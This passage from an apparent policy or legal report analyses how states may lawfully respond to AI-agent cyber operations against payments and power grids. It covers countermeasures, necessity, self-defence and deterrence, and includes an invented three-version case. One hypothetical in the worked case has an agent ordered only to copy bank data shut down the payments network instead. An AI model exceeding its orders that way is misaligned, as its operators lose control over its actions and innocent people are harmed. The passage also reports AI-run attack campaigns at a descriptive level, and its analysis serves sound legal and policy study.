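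The response does not have to resemble the original wrong or target the people who committed it. Schmitt suggests that the victim of an unlawful cyber operation could close its territorial sea to the responsible state's ships, which normally have a right of innocent passage. It could also respond with a cyber operation. According to Delerue in *States' Discourse on Third-Party and Collective Countermeasures in Cyberspace*, no state has publicly justified a cyber operation as a countermeasure, though some may have carried one out in secret.

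The victim must first call on the responsible state to stop, and must normally announce that it intends to take countermeasures and offer to negotiate. A warning can ruin a cyber countermeasure by giving the target time to prepare, so the national positions collected in CCDCOE's *Countermeasures* allow exceptions. Austria and the Czech Republic waive notification in urgent cases, and Costa Rica drops the procedural requirements when they would defeat the purpose of the measure. A participant at the Estonian Ministry of Foreign Affairs' workshops noted that if a state acts covertly, the target may not realise that it is facing a countermeasure. It would then not know what it had to do to end the measure.

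Countermeasures must also be proportionate to the injury, taking into account the gravity of the breach and the rights at stake. They should be reversible as far as possible, although Denmark says it is unclear what this means for cyber operations. Temporarily blocking access to a state database is easier to defend than destroying its records. Finally, a countermeasure must not involve force.

Countermeasures may not involve force, so the adviser's classification of the original shutdown affects how the cabinet can respond. If the adviser argues that it was a use of force, then the obvious countermeasure, shutting down the attacker's own payments network for four days, would be one too, and therefore illegal. Calling the original shutdown only a breach of sovereignty or an unlawful intervention would leave the cabinet freer to respond in kind. A measure that nobody could mistake for force,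 such as suspending a trade agreement with the responsible state, would be safer.

While payments are down, the cabinet can use countermeasures to get them restored. Once payments work again, Schmitt would still allow countermeasures to obtain any compensation the other state owes. One passage in Denmark's position limits countermeasures to the period in which the illegal acts continue, but the position also names reparation as one of their aims. Countermeasures have to stop if the shutdown has ended and both governments have submitted the dispute in good faith to a court whose decisions bind them.

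If criminals carried out the shutdown and no state directed them, the cabinet cannot take countermeasures for the shutdown itself. It may still have a claim against a host state that knew about the operation and could have stopped it but chose not to. Schmitt would then allow the victim to disrupt the criminals' computers on that state's territory to make the state meet its duty to act. A host that tried and failed, or lacked the technical means, has not breached the duty. The United States and the United Kingdom do not accept that this duty is yet binding in cyberspace, so they would struggle to rely on the argument.

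### The plea of necessity

If the victim doesn't know who attacked it, or the computers it needs to reach are in a country that has done nothing wrong, the plea of necessity may excuse a response that would otherwise be illegal. The plea applies only if an essential interest of the state is in grave and imminent peril and the response is the only way to protect it. The response must not seriously damage an essential interest of another state. Under the Articles on State Responsibility, a state also loses the plea if it contributed to the danger, so a government that had ignored repeated warnings about its payments network might not be able to use it.

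The International Law Commission gives the example of the *Torrey Canyon*, a Liberian tanker that ran aground outside British territorial waters in 1967 and spilled oil towards the coast. After other measures failed, Britain bombed the wreck to burn off the remaining oil, and no state protested. Hungary pleaded ecological necessity for abandoning work on a dam project with Czechoslovakia, but the International Court of Justice rejected the plea in 1997, finding that the dangers were not sufficiently established or imminent and that Hungary had other ways to deal with them.

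Whether an interest is essential depends on the circumstances, and an official label of "critical infrastructure" is not decisive. Schmitt compares an operation against a hospital's system for booking routine appointments, which would not qualify, with one against blood banks during a natural disaster, which arguably would. If other systems can keep patients safe, the peril is not grave.

Several governments have said they might use the plea of necessity. France, quoted in CCDCOE's *Plea of necessity*, does not rule it out for a cyberattack below the threshold of an armed attack, but says its response would remain peaceful. The Czech Republic, also quoted there, reserves the plea for exceptional cases when there is no other real way to deal with the peril.

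Suppose that on the second day of the shutdown, engineers find that the agents are running on rented servers in a neutral country, but do not know who rented them. The cabinet should first ask that country's government to switch the servers off. If the government cannot do so in time and food distribution is starting to fail, the cabinet could plausibly plead necessity for a brief operation that disables only those servers. If people are managing with cash, the plea would probably fail. Once payments are working again, there is no imminent peril unless another shutdown is about to begin.

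### Self-defence

Self-defence is the only one of the four responses that clearly permits force without Security Council authorisation, and it requires an armed attack. Even then, the force must be necessary and proportionate.

A victim may use force in self-defence only if it cannot stop the attack without force. This requirement, called necessity, is different from the plea of necessity. A victim whose security software is already keeping the attackers out may not launch a missile or a destructive cyber operation against them. Proportionality limits how much force the victim may use. Schmitt considers it unlawful to conduct widespread forceful operations against computer systems throughout the attacker's country if disabling the computers behind the attack would end it.

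The victim does not have to respond by the same means as the attacker. It may answer a cyber armed attack with missiles, or a conventional one with a cyber operation, as Schmitt and Pakkam note. Poland explains that a right to respond only by cyber means could be worthless against an attacker that hardly depends on computers.

### How much force a bloodless outage could justify

Consider a much graver case than the payments shutdown. AI agents have cut off most of a country's electricity for three weeks, and the outage continues. Nobody has died, but enough states accept that the operation is an armed attack for the country's cabinet to consider using force. Investigators have traced the agents to a data centre run by the attacker's army.

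If engineers can restore power by removing the agents from the grid and keeping them out, force is unnecessary. If they can't, the next option is to disable the data centre with a cyber operation. This would target the source of the outage and probably hurt no one, but the cabinet would have to check whether the centre's computers also supported hospitals or other civilian services.

A missile strike on the data centre is harder to justify because it could kill people in response to an operation that killed nobody. The strike could still be lawful if nothing milder would work and proportionality depends only on what is needed to end the attack. In *Oil Platforms*, however, the International Court of Justice also compared the scale of the American response with the damage to a mined warship whose crew had all survived. The cabinet should be ready to meet both tests, for example by striking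 when the building is nearly empty. Bombing the attacker's power stations to cause an equal blackout would fail the first test because it would punish the attacker's population without stopping the agents.

AI agents make the test of necessity harder to satisfy, because copies may be running on rented machines in several countries. If those copies would keep working after the data centre was destroyed, the strike would not restore power, and the cabinet would struggle to justify it as self-defence. The case for force would be stronger if the agents relied on instructions sent from that building.

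Suppose instead that the power has come back before the cabinet meets. Under the requirement of immediacy, the right of self-defence ends when the attack is over. Schmitt makes an exception if the victim reasonably concludes that the attacker intends further operations of the same gravity, in which case it can treat them as one continuing campaign. Agents still hidden in the grid or recovered instructions naming the next target would support that conclusion. Without evidence of another attack, the cabinet would have to seek compensation, if necessary through countermeasures.

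### NATO's Article 5

Allies may use force to help the victim of an armed attack if it asks them to. According to Schmitt and Pakkam, the legal basis for Article 5 of NATO's founding treaty is the right to seek such help under Article 51 of the Charter.

Invoking Article 5 is a political decision. The North Atlantic Council, in which all 32 allies sit, decides by consensus, so one government can block it. If the Council agrees, each ally must assist with "such action as it deems necessary", which may include armed force but could also mean sending engineers and spare transformers. The Council has invoked the article only once, after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its statement the next day was conditional on a finding that the attacks had been directed from abroad, which the allies confirmed three weeks later after American officials briefed them on the evidence.

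Consensus in the Council cannot turn a lesser operation into an armed attack. If the allies invoked Article 5 over the payments shutdown, they could send experts and money, but a missile strike would still have no basis in Article 51. If the Council refused to invoke Article 5 after an armed attack, the victim would still have the right to defend itself, and individual allies could still help it.

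### Whether other states may take countermeasures for the victim

Most disabling operations will fall short of an armed attack, and many of their victims have little ability to respond online. In May 2019 Kersti Kaljulaid, the president of Estonia, whose websites had been attacked in 2007, proposed that uninjured states should be able to take countermeasures in support of an injured one. In September 2019 France rejected the idea, saying that the law did not authorise collective countermeasures.

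Nine more states had commented by early 2025, but not all on the same kind of countermeasure. Delerue distinguishes countermeasures that a victim asks another state to take from those that a state takes because the wrongdoer broke a rule owed to every state, such as the ban on aggression. Estonia treated the first kind as lawful in its 2021 statement, while Poland, Austria and Colombia accept the second. Costa Rica accepts both, and Ireland appears to as well, though its wording is unclear. New Zealand is open to acting at a victim's request in limited circumstances, while Canada does not yet see enough state practice to call such measures lawful. The British and Danish statements are ambiguous.

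Supporters of collective countermeasures argue that the present rule favours states strong enough to strike back on their own. Strasberg and Gherezghiher (2025) also see this technological imbalance between states as the reason such measures are appealing. Supporters add that it is odd to let allies use force together after an armed attack but forbid them to take milder steps together after a lesser attack.

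The case against letting uninjured states join in countermeasures is that these are already open to abuse, because each state judges for itself whether it has been wronged. In 2017, Bahrain, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates blockaded Qatar by land, sea and air and defended the blockade as a countermeasure. Letting uninjured states join in would give powerful governments more opportunities for abuse. In paragraph 249 of *Nicaragua*, the International Court of Justice said that only the victims of the acts alleged against Nicaragua could have been justified in taking proportionate countermeasures. James Crawford, who led the International Law Commission's final work on state responsibility, thought the Court might have decided differently if the victims had asked for help.

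France and Canada probably still have the better account of existing law. Only 11 of the 33 states with published positions had commented on the subject, and seven of those belonged to the UN's group of Western European and other states.

Helping a victim to act for itself is less disputed. Dias (2024) concludes in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace* that other states may assist the victim's own countermeasures if their assistance breaks no other rule. In the payments case, an ally could send investigators, share intelligence and help to rebuild the network. But if the ally's cyber command broke into the attacking state's systems, the ally might itself be violating that state's sovereignty, and France's position would not excuse the violation.

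Although the shutdown was not an armed attack, whether it was a use of force could affect which states may respond. Each state owes all others a duty not to use force. If the shutdown breached that duty, Austria's and Colombia's reasoning could support countermeasures by states that were not injured, but a breach of sovereignty alone would not be enough. Austria expects that cyber operations will rarely break rules owed to all states.

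### Acting before an attack lands

Anticipatory self-defence is the use of force against an armed attack that has not yet begun. The traditional test comes from an incident in 1837, when British forces crossed into the United States and destroyed the *Caroline*, a steamer supplying rebels in Canada. The American secretary of state, Daniel Webster, later wrote that the need for self-defence had to be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Lawyers usually take this to mean that the attack must be about to happen.

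Most of the Tallinn experts thought this test would usually be unworkable for cyber operations, which can begin with no visible preparation. They preferred to ask whether the victim was about to lose its last chance to defend itself effectively. Schmitt divides this "last window of opportunity" test into three conditions. The attacker must be able to carry out an armed attack and intend to do so, and the victim must be unable to defend itself effectively if it waits any longer. If any condition is missing, force is preventive and therefore illegal. Australia has adopted this approach, arguing that a state should not have to wait for an attack that could begin in a split second and kill many people.

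The African Union is more reserved. In its common position, it calls anticipatory self-defence controversial, notes that Article 51 applies "if an armed attack occurs", and favours reading exceptions to the ban on force narrowly. Schmitt and Pakkam cannot tell whether the African Union objects to anticipatory self-defence in general or only to its use in cyberspace. France accepts anticipatory self-defence against an attack that is imminent and certain, but not against one that is merely possible.

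These tests give similar answers for hidden access a foreign state has planted in a power grid. Under the *Caroline* standard, access that has lain unused for two years is not an instant threat. Under the newer test, it may prove that the other state can attack, but not that it has decided to. An intruder's aim can shift quickly from spying to disruption, as Interface's *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025) notes. Tools designed to damage industrial equipment are better evidence of a hostile purpose than access alone. But a victim that has found the access can usually remove it, so its last chance to defend itself has not passed and force is unnecessary.

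The answer could change if the victim learned that the attacker had given the order, and knew that other access points existed but couldn't find them in time. The expected attack would still have to be serious enough to justify force. An expected four-day payments failure would not justify force in advance, since it would not justify force afterwards.

Countermeasures may be a more practical answer to planted access. The Tallinn experts disagreed about whether merely placing malware in another state's systems violates its sovereignty. A government that believes it does can demand removal and take countermeasures at once, and Denmark says states need not suffer actual harm first. A government that sees no breach yet has less room to act. Austria holds that the law of state responsibility cannot justify preventive measures, such as planting dormant destructive code in another state's networks,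 before that state has acted unlawfully. The Dutch defence ministry's 2025 cyber strategy, quoted by CEPA, a Washington think tank, refers to "preemptively eliminating hacker groups" before they attack. Doing this on foreign computers would need its own legal basis, such as the host state's consent.

Agents that can act in minutes worsen the problems with both tests. Under the *Caroline* standard, the victim might have no usable time between the moment an attack became imminent and the moment the power failed. The newer test lets the victim act earlier, but the speed of attacks can make it too permissive. If any rival with capable agents could strike within minutes, a nervous government might conclude that its last chance to act was always about to disappear. Evidence that the rival has decided to attack is therefore essential, and the speed of its agents does not show that it has.

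### The danger of automated retaliation

A government might respond to fast attacks by authorising AI agents to strike back without waiting for an official. The greatest legal risk is that the agents would hit the wrong country. Brazil warns that attackers can disguise their identity, and that the speed of cyber operations makes escalation more likely. An agent may correctly identify, within seconds, the computer an attack came from, but a criminal could have hijacked that computer from somewhere else.

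Most of the Tallinn experts thought that a state takes countermeasures at its own risk, so even a reasonable mistake makes it responsible for an unlawful act. The Czech Republic likewise accepts that an injured state may itself act unlawfully if its assessment is incorrect. For self-defence, by contrast, Schmitt requires only that the victim acted reasonably, because waiting could have severe consequences. A forceful response would be hard to call reasonable if no one had examined the evidence.

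The exceptions for urgent cases excuse a government from giving notice, but not from identifying the responsible state or keeping its response proportionate. A country struck by mistake would itself become an injured state with the right to take countermeasures. If it had also automated its response, the two systems could exchange several responses before anyone checked the original attribution.

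A government can avoid most of this risk by limiting automatic responses to its own networks. Agents can block traffic and isolate infected computers within milliseconds, even if the government doesn't know who is responsible. An official should approve any operation that affects computers abroad.

### The options at each level

The table covers operations that the victim can attribute to a state, except where it mentions an unknown attacker. If the operation broke no international rule, as with most espionage, the victim can ordinarily respond only with retorsion.

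| Response | Unlawful but below force | In the threshold gap | Armed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retorsion | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Countermeasures by the victim | Yes, without force and normally after a demand to stop | Yes, but copying the original operation could itself be a use of force | Yes, including to obtain compensation after the attack ends |
| Plea of necessity | Only if an essential interest is in grave and imminent peril; the attacker may be unknown | Same conditions | Same conditions; useful if the attacker is unknown |
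| Force in self-defence | No | No on the majority view; yes on the American view, if necessary and proportionate | Yes, if necessary and proportionate, while the attack is imminent or continuing |
| Help from other states | Lawful assistance; countermeasures on the victim's behalf are disputed | Lawful assistance; some states' positions could support countermeasures because the ban on force is owed to all | Collective self-defence at the victim's request, through Article 5 if the NATO allies agree |

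## A worked case in three versions

In this invented case, State A has 10 million people and produces $500 billion of goods and services a year, or about $1.37 billion a day. A military unit of State B directs AI agents against State A. State A knows of no deaths, and its engineers find no broken equipment. Its legal adviser has to classify three versions of the operation, which differ in what the agents disable and for how long.

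State B is responsible in every version, because a military unit is an organ of its state. The Dutch government, quoted in CCDCOE's *National position of the Netherlands (2019)*, considers that the proof a victim needs depends on how serious the breach and the planned response are, and that the burden of proof for self-defence is heavy. We assume that State A can prove the unit ran the agents.

### Version 1: one generator for four days

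The agents shut down a 40-megawatt generator for four days, and the rest of the grid covers the shortfall. The generator would have produced 3,840 megawatt-hours in that time, worth $384,000 at $100 each. That is less than 0.0001 percent of State A's yearly output.

The operation may be unlawful even though the loss is tiny. In CCDCOE's *National position of France (2019)*, France says any effect a foreign state organ produces on French territory by digital means breaches its sovereignty. The Netherlands also treats sovereignty as a binding rule but considers its exact limits in cyberspace unsettled.

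A use of force is much harder to establish. Under France's list of factors, a military unit's break-in to an energy company's systems would support State A's case, but the slight effects would weaken it. The adviser should conclude that the shutdown was probably not a use of force and clearly not an armed attack.

State A can expel diplomats and demand compensation. If State B refuses to pay, a proportionate countermeasure might be to withhold a similar sum that State A owes State B under a treaty.

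### Version 2: 12 days without card or bank payments

Card payments and bank transfers fail across State A for 12 days. Daily output falls by 15 percent, or about $205 million. The total loss is about $2.5 billion, or 0.5 percent of yearly output. People can still use cash, and the banks lose no records.

The adviser has a reasonable argument that this was a use of force. Norway accepts that sabotaging a state's banks may be one, and the Netherlands does not rule this out if the economic impact is very serious. Dutch senators asked the defence minister, Dilan Yeşilgöz-Zegerius, about a Russian cyberattack that shuts down Schiphol airport or the port of Rotterdam by disrupting computers. She replied in *Nadere vragen inzake kabinetsreactie op het AIV-advies 'Hybride dreigingen en maatschappelijke weerbaarheid'* (2026) that this too could be a use of force, depending on its scale and impact,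 and that in the worst case a cyberattack could lead to the invocation of NATO's Article 5.

It is less clear whether Version 2 was an armed attack. AIV and CAVV's *Cyber Warfare* (2011), by two bodies that advise the Dutch government, concludes that "a disruption of banking transactions" is not an armed attack, but that an attack on "the entire financial system" could well be equated with one. The advisers looked for disruption of the state or society, not just delays to normal business. According to Oorsprong, Ducheine and Pijpers's *Armed Attack in Cyberspace* (2021), Ank Bijleveld, then defence minister, went further in 2018 and said that an attack on the entire Dutch financial system would qualify. A year later, the government took a more cautious formal position and noted the lack of international consensus.

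State A's government can still govern, and no bank has collapsed, so Version 2 looks more like disrupted transactions than the loss of a whole financial system. The outage also falls just short of the "weeks" that the working rule requires for a contested case. The adviser should tell the cabinet that Version 2 was not an armed attack, but that it comes closer to one than the other two versions.

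During the 12 days, State A could take countermeasures that do not involve force. The Dutch government's example is a cyber operation to shut down the systems the other state is using for its attack. If the agents were running on servers in a third country, State A might instead plead necessity. The Netherlands counts the banking system as an essential interest, but would not accept mere inconvenience as a sufficient danger. Once payments resume, State A can seek compensation for the $2.5 billion.

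### Version 3: 300 short power cuts

Over 60 days the agents cause 300 local power cuts, or five a day. Each lasts six hours and affects 20,000 people. Together they add up to 36 million person-hours without electricity, the same as a nationwide blackout of 3.6 hours. On average, about 25,000 people, or 0.25% of the population, are without power at any moment.

State A needs evidence for each power cut it adds to the total. If investigators could link only 180 of the 300 to State B's unit, the total would fall to 21.6 million person-hours, equivalent to a nationwide blackout of about two hours and ten minutes.

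A six-hour local power cut that damages nothing is unlikely to be a use of force. The series of cuts is easier to describe as a use of force, because a foreign military unit repeatedly cut off an essential service. France would let State A add the cuts together, but under Graham's narrower rule, State A might have no cuts that count.

Even if State A can add up all 300 power cuts, the total is too small to be an armed attack. A single operation that blacked out the whole country for 3.6 hours would not be an armed attack, so the same disruption spread over two months is not one either. But unlike the victim of one short outage, State A has time to demand that State B stop and to take countermeasures if the power cuts continue.

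### The results under four readings

The table's last column applies a physical-harm test to both thresholds. For armed attacks, it follows Dinstein, who requires "loss of life or significant destruction of property" (quoted by Oorsprong and colleagues).

| Question | United States | France | Netherlands | Physical harm required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Version 1: use of force? | Probably not | No clear answer: a military unit did it, but the effects were slight | Probably not | No |
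| Version 1: armed attack? | Probably not | No | No | No |
| Version 2: use of force? | No clear answer: no injury or destruction, but other factors count | Probably | No clear answer: "cannot be ruled out" | No |
| Version 2: armed attack? | No clear answer, for the same reason | No clear answer: economic damage counts, but not if it is limited or reversible | No clear answer, though the 2011 advice suggests not | No |
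| Version 3: use of force? | Probably not | No clear answer | No clear answer: depends on scale and impact | No |
| Version 3: armed attack? | Probably not | Probably not: State A may add up the power cuts, but the total is small | Probably not | No |

The United States has the lowest threshold for self-defence, but it looks mainly for physical harm, so its position may help State A less than France's does. Schmitt and Pakkam do not list the United States among the few governments that have directly addressed economic harm.

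The American wording raises another doubt about Version 2 because it rules out a further threshold only for "deadly force". Even if the United States accepted that a payments failure was a use of force, it might not consider the failure deadly.

### Changing one fact at a time

Suppose doctors find a month later that five people died during the payments failure because they could not buy medicine. Mortality statistics alone would probably not have revealed these deaths. If 90,000 people die in State A each year, about 2,960 would normally die in any 12 days, and that total often varies by about 50 by chance.

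The five deaths strengthen the case that the attack was a use of force if State B should have foreseen them, though they might be too indirect to count under the United States' view. They would not meet France's standard of "substantial loss of life" for an armed attack. Payments resumed weeks ago, so unless another attack is coming, the deaths can increase State A's claim for compensation but cannot justify a strike.

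**Permanent damage to equipment.** Suppose the agents in Version 1 wreck the generator, and a new one costs $40 million, about a hundred times the value of the lost electricity. All four readings would point to a use of force, since a missile that did the same damage would clearly be one. The United States would probably also consider it an armed attack. The other three readings require graver harm, and it is doubtful that losing one generator is enough when nobody is hurt and the grid holds.

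Physical damage would change Version 3 much more. If each power cut destroyed a transformer, State A would have suffered 300 acts of physical destruction by one military unit. France's approach would support treating them as one armed attack, as would a physical-harm reading that lets a victim add incidents together. While the campaign continued, State A could use force if nothing milder would stop it.

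In Version 2, ruined servers would make it easier to prove a use of force, but they would add little to the gravity of the operation if engineers replaced them within the 12 days. Losing the only copy of the country's bank records would add more. Under the working rule, it is contested whether lasting damage to essential records amounts to an armed attack, and someone who requires physical harm would still say it does not.

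**An agent that exceeded its orders.** Suppose State B's unit told its agents only to copy bank data, but they shut down the payments network instead. State B remains responsible, though its intentions would count in its favour under the American list of factors and perhaps the French one. In comments on a draft UN report, the Netherlands supported an "effects-based approach" and also recognised autonomous cyber operations as a potentially severe threat. This suggests the Dutch would give little weight to whether an agent or an officer chose to stop the payments.

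The change weakens State A's argument that Version 2 was a use of force, but State A still has a right to compensation for an unlawful operation. The change matters less in Version 3, because State B might plausibly call the first few power cuts a mistake, but not the three-hundredth, after two months in which it could have stopped the agents.

Extending the failure from 12 days to 90 moves Version 2 furthest toward the threshold. If output stays 15 percent below normal, the loss rises to about $18.5 billion, or 3.7 percent of yearly output. France could reasonably call that "considerable" economic damage and an armed attack, though its own example is graver. The 2011 Dutch advice would support the same conclusion if the failure threatened the stability of the state, but the Dutch government's own position would still leave the question open. The United States would still have no injury or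 destruction to point to unless the long failure caused deaths, and a strict physical-harm test would still exclude Version 2.

The adviser would therefore move Version 2 into the contested category. If the cabinet met on day 80 with payments still down, it could at least argue that force was needed to end a continuing attack. The same change makes no difference to Version 1, because after 90 days the lost electricity would be worth $8.6 million and the grid would still be working.

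### What the numbers cannot settle

No state has published a figure for the point at which an operation becomes an armed attack. Oorsprong and colleagues note that Switzerland says there are no binding quantitative or qualitative guidelines. France has a five-level scale for cyberattacks and says the top level may qualify, but it defines that level in words, as an emergency with an "extreme impact".

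The same scholars propose their own figures for the Netherlands. An attack on the financial system would qualify if it cost at least €50 billion or caused "serious societal survivability problems" for at least a million people. They suggest that other countries could convert these figures into shares of output and population. Each figure is roughly 6 percent of the Dutch total, which in State A would be about $30 billion or 600,000 people.

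The losses in Version 2 fall far short of $30 billion. At $205 million a day, payments would have to fail for about five months to reach that figure. Version 2 could meet the threshold for the number of people affected much sooner, because the failure affects almost everyone in State A. That would depend on how many of them had "serious survivability problems", a term the scholars acknowledge has no clear definition.

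Their figures also depend on the target. One death could be enough if agents disabled a flood barrier, whereas a power cut would have to leave more than 1,000 people dead, seriously injured or chronically ill, or meet one of the other figures. A gap that large is hard to derive from the words "scale and effects", even if one can reasonably ask for more evidence when the harm is indirect.

The scholars adapted the figures from a Dutch ministry's ranking of vital services, which was not designed for classifying attacks, and then interviewed five Dutch experts. They cite the attacks of 11 September 2001 as support, because the 2,977 deaths and about $31 billion of direct damage both fall within the ranges they started from. This is weak evidence, because an attack clearly above the threshold cannot show where the threshold lies.

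Even an agreed figure would leave open what to measure. The loss in Version 2 can be stated as 15 percent of output while the failure lasts, 0.5 percent of output for the year, or about $250 per person. All three are accurate, but the first sounds like an economic emergency and the last like a large household bill. The person-hours in Version 3 raise a similar problem, because a nationwide blackout and 300 local ones could have the same total, but only the nationwide one would strain every hospital at once.

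Governments have little reason to settle these questions in advance. The Dutch senators also asked Yeşilgöz-Zegerius whether the Netherlands could respond to a major Russian cyberattack by cutting off St Petersburg's electricity for a week. She declined to discuss hypothetical scenarios and said the government would have to decide each case separately.

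## Whether cheap AI disruption weakens deterrence

State A could not lawfully use force in any of the three basic versions of the worked case, and State B's planners could have worked that out before launching the agents. If the operation is also cheap, they may see little reason to hold back. The law would then leave states exposed to a kind of harm that AI is making easier to cause. Whether this is happening depends on what attackers expect to gain and lose, so the adviser needs evidence of that as well as knowledge of the law.

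### Punishment and denial

Deterrence means dissuading an adversary from attacking by convincing it that it would end up worse off. Deterrence by punishment depends on the threat of retaliation, such as sanctions or air strikes. Deterrence by denial depends on defences that would make the attack fail or achieve little, such as a backup payments system that takes over within minutes.

Schneider (2018), in *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, compares deterrence by denial with deterrence by punishment. Denial works against many kinds of attacker and requires neither strong proof of who they are nor the political will to retaliate, but the defences may not be technically good enough. Punishment sends a clearer signal and offers a wide choice of penalties, but it has to be proportionate and may lead to escalation.

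The legal thresholds mainly affect deterrence by punishment, because a government has to justify many of the penalties it might impose but can build a backup system without justifying it.

In *Legal Deterrence by Denial*, Maass (2025) argues that international law has helped to create the "gray zone" of aggression short of war. On this view, the law limits the victim's response, but its shared rules also let governments predict which acts will probably provoke military retaliation. An aggressor can then choose methods that probably will not, including cyberattacks and the use of proxies.

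### The argument in numbers

Those who think AI weakens deterrence argue that agents make each operation cheaper, so more governments and private groups can afford one. Agents also make it harder to establish who was responsible, so an attacker is less likely to face punishment, while the most severe penalty the law allows stays the same.

A simple model makes the argument easier to test. An attacker who weighs gains against losses will act when:

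gain > cost + (chance of punishment × penalty)

The table applies the model to invented numbers. The last column shows what the attacker expects to be left with.

| Situation | Gain | Cost | Chance of punishment | Penalty | Net result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI agents | 3 | 2 | 0.3 | 10 | −2 |
| Agents cut the cost | 3 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 10 | −0.1 |
| Responsibility also becomes harder to prove | 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | +0.9 |
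| Better defences then cut the gain | 1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 10 | −1.1 |

At first the attacker expects to lose 2, so it does not attack. Cheap agents remove nearly all of that expected loss, but an attack only becomes worthwhile once the chance of punishment also falls. Better defences then make attacking unprofitable again, even though attackers are no easier to identify.

The legal limit matters most in the third row. To deter that attacker by punishment alone, the victim would need a penalty above 14.5. If the law caps the penalty at 10, the victim has to raise the chance of punishment above 29 percent instead. When an operation cost 2, a chance just above 10 percent was enough.

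Lower costs also bring in attackers with less to gain. At a 20 percent chance of punishment, an operation that cost 2 was worthwhile only for someone who expected to gain more than 4. At a cost of 0.1, it is worthwhile for anyone who expects to gain more than 2.1. The attacker would save only another 0.1 if the agents were free, so any further change has to come mainly from the other three terms.

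The model assumes that the attacker weighs the consequences and has something to lose. A criminal whose own government protects him may face almost no penalty, in which case his decision depends on the gain and the cost.

### Evidence that attacks are getting cheaper

The evidence is strongest that AI reduces the human labour an attempted attack requires. People did only a small part of the tactical work in the espionage campaign that Anthropic uncovered in 2025. UT Austin RSOC's *An AI ran a cyberattack campaign on its own* (2026) describes a more extreme case, which the security company Palo Alto Networks analysed in July 2026. After a single instruction from a person, an AI agent did in minutes what the company called hundreds of hours of target analysis. The campaign tried more than 460 targets.

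However, the agent did not break into any of them by itself, and the attacker got into three systems by hand. Ordinary security settings kept the agent out, though the company's researchers thought it would have broken into targets with weaker settings. The case shows that attempts have become very cheap, but gives less evidence of what a successful attack costs.

Tests of stronger models suggest that success is becoming easier too. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak 2026) reports results from Britain's AI Security Institute for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic kept from general release because of its hacking ability. The model solved expert-level hacking challenges 73 percent of the time and was the first to complete a simulated 32-step network intrusion. It struggled to get into a hardened network with active defenders, and a national payments system should have that level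 of protection. Anthropic had produced a newer model, Mythos 5, by July 2026, so these results are best read as a minimum estimate of what AI models can do.

Nobody has a reliable figure for the fall in cost. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, notes that the highest estimates for offensive operations are about a million times the lowest. The drop from 2 to 0.1 in the table therefore shows only the direction of the change.

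Hostile cyber activity against British infrastructure is already common. Richard Horne, the head of the National Cyber Security Centre, said that it had managed more than 200 incidents affecting critical infrastructure and its suppliers in the year to May 2026, according to RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*. The centre believed that about 75 percent, or roughly 150, had links to state actors. Horne did not say how many involved AI or interrupted a service, and one year's total cannot show a trend. The high share linked to states suggests that established adversaries, more than newcomers, were still the main problem for British infrastructure.

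### Evidence on the chance of punishment

AI could make attackers either harder or easier to identify. Shared tools and planted clues already complicate the task, and Lohn expects attackers to leave fewer human clues when software does more of the work. But investigators can use AI to find connections between attacks that people would miss, and to reach a conclusion while the incident is still under way. Political motives, payments and ownership of the servers controlling the attack may still point to the culprit.

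Lohn also thinks governments could use AI agents in place of human proxies, and in greater numbers. In *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone*, Sukin and Hedgecock (2026) report a survey experiment that suggests how much a proxy can protect its sponsor. They asked 735 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia. When the attacker was the Iranian army, 27 percent chose a physical attack on Iran. When the attackers were insurgents sponsored by Iran, only 7 percent did, although 71 percent of that group thought Iran's ties to the insurgents were strong.

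The cadets spared the sponsor even when they had little doubt that it was connected to the attackers. Better technical evidence may therefore not restore the chance of punishment in the model. A government could trace an operation to a criminal group, believe that a foreign intelligence service was behind it, and still punish only the criminals.

Secrecy weakens threats as well. According to an article in War on the Rocks, cyber capabilities often lose their value once a government reveals them, because adversaries can repair the weaknesses they exploit. A state can display a missile to make its threats believable, but demonstrating a cyber operation may make the next one less likely to work. AI's overall effect on the chance of punishment is uncertain, and the fall from 0.3 to 0.2 is the least well-supported step in the table.

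### What survey experiments suggest about the penalty

In a study published in full in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether people want the same retaliation for cyber and physical attacks with equal effects. Each participant read one of nine scenarios, in which a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on an American power plant caused economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout.

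In an early summary for the political science site Good Authority, Kreps and Schneider described the answers of almost 1,100 Americans. After a cyberattack that killed thousands, 42 percent were willing to retaliate with air strikes, compared with 55 percent after a conventional attack and 62 percent after a nuclear one. If the nine groups were equal in size, each had only about 120 people, so the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is imprecise. It still suggests that people may respond less forcefully to the same number of deaths when a cyberattack caused them.

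The second large experiment compared lethal attacks with attacks that kill nobody. In October 2018, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021), in *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, showed realistic television news reports to most of their 1,848 participants in the United States, Britain and Israel, while a control group saw no report. In the lethal version, terrorists derailed a train, killing seven passengers and critically injuring ten. In the non-lethal version, they stole tens of millions of dollars from passengers' credit cards. The researchers also varied whether the terrorists used cyber or conventional means.

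Participants then rated their support for cyber and missile strikes on a scale from 1 to 6. Those who saw the non-lethal cyberattack rated them about 0.4 points lower than those who saw the lethal conventional attack. Support for retaliation was as high after a lethal cyberattack as after a lethal conventional one. Shandler and colleagues concluded that a cyberattack has to reach a "lethality threshold" before the public reacts as it does to conventional terrorism. The difference came mainly from British and Israeli participants, and the researchers found no such effect among Americans.

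Together, the experiments indicate that an attacker who uses computers and kills nobody can expect less public demand for force. A narrow reading of "armed attack" would have a similar effect, although the participants were not applying the law. But stealing from credit cards is very different from leaving a country without electricity for three weeks, and the attackers in the video were terrorists, not a government. Neither experiment shows how people would react to a long, bloodless shutdown of an essential service.

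The West Point results seem to suggest the opposite, since 40.7 percent of the cadets escalated after a cyberattack and only 5 percent after an armed one, but much of the difference comes from how escalation was defined. The cadets had more ways to escalate after a cyberattack, because responding to it with a physical attack counted as escalation, whereas the same response to an armed attack could count as answering in kind.

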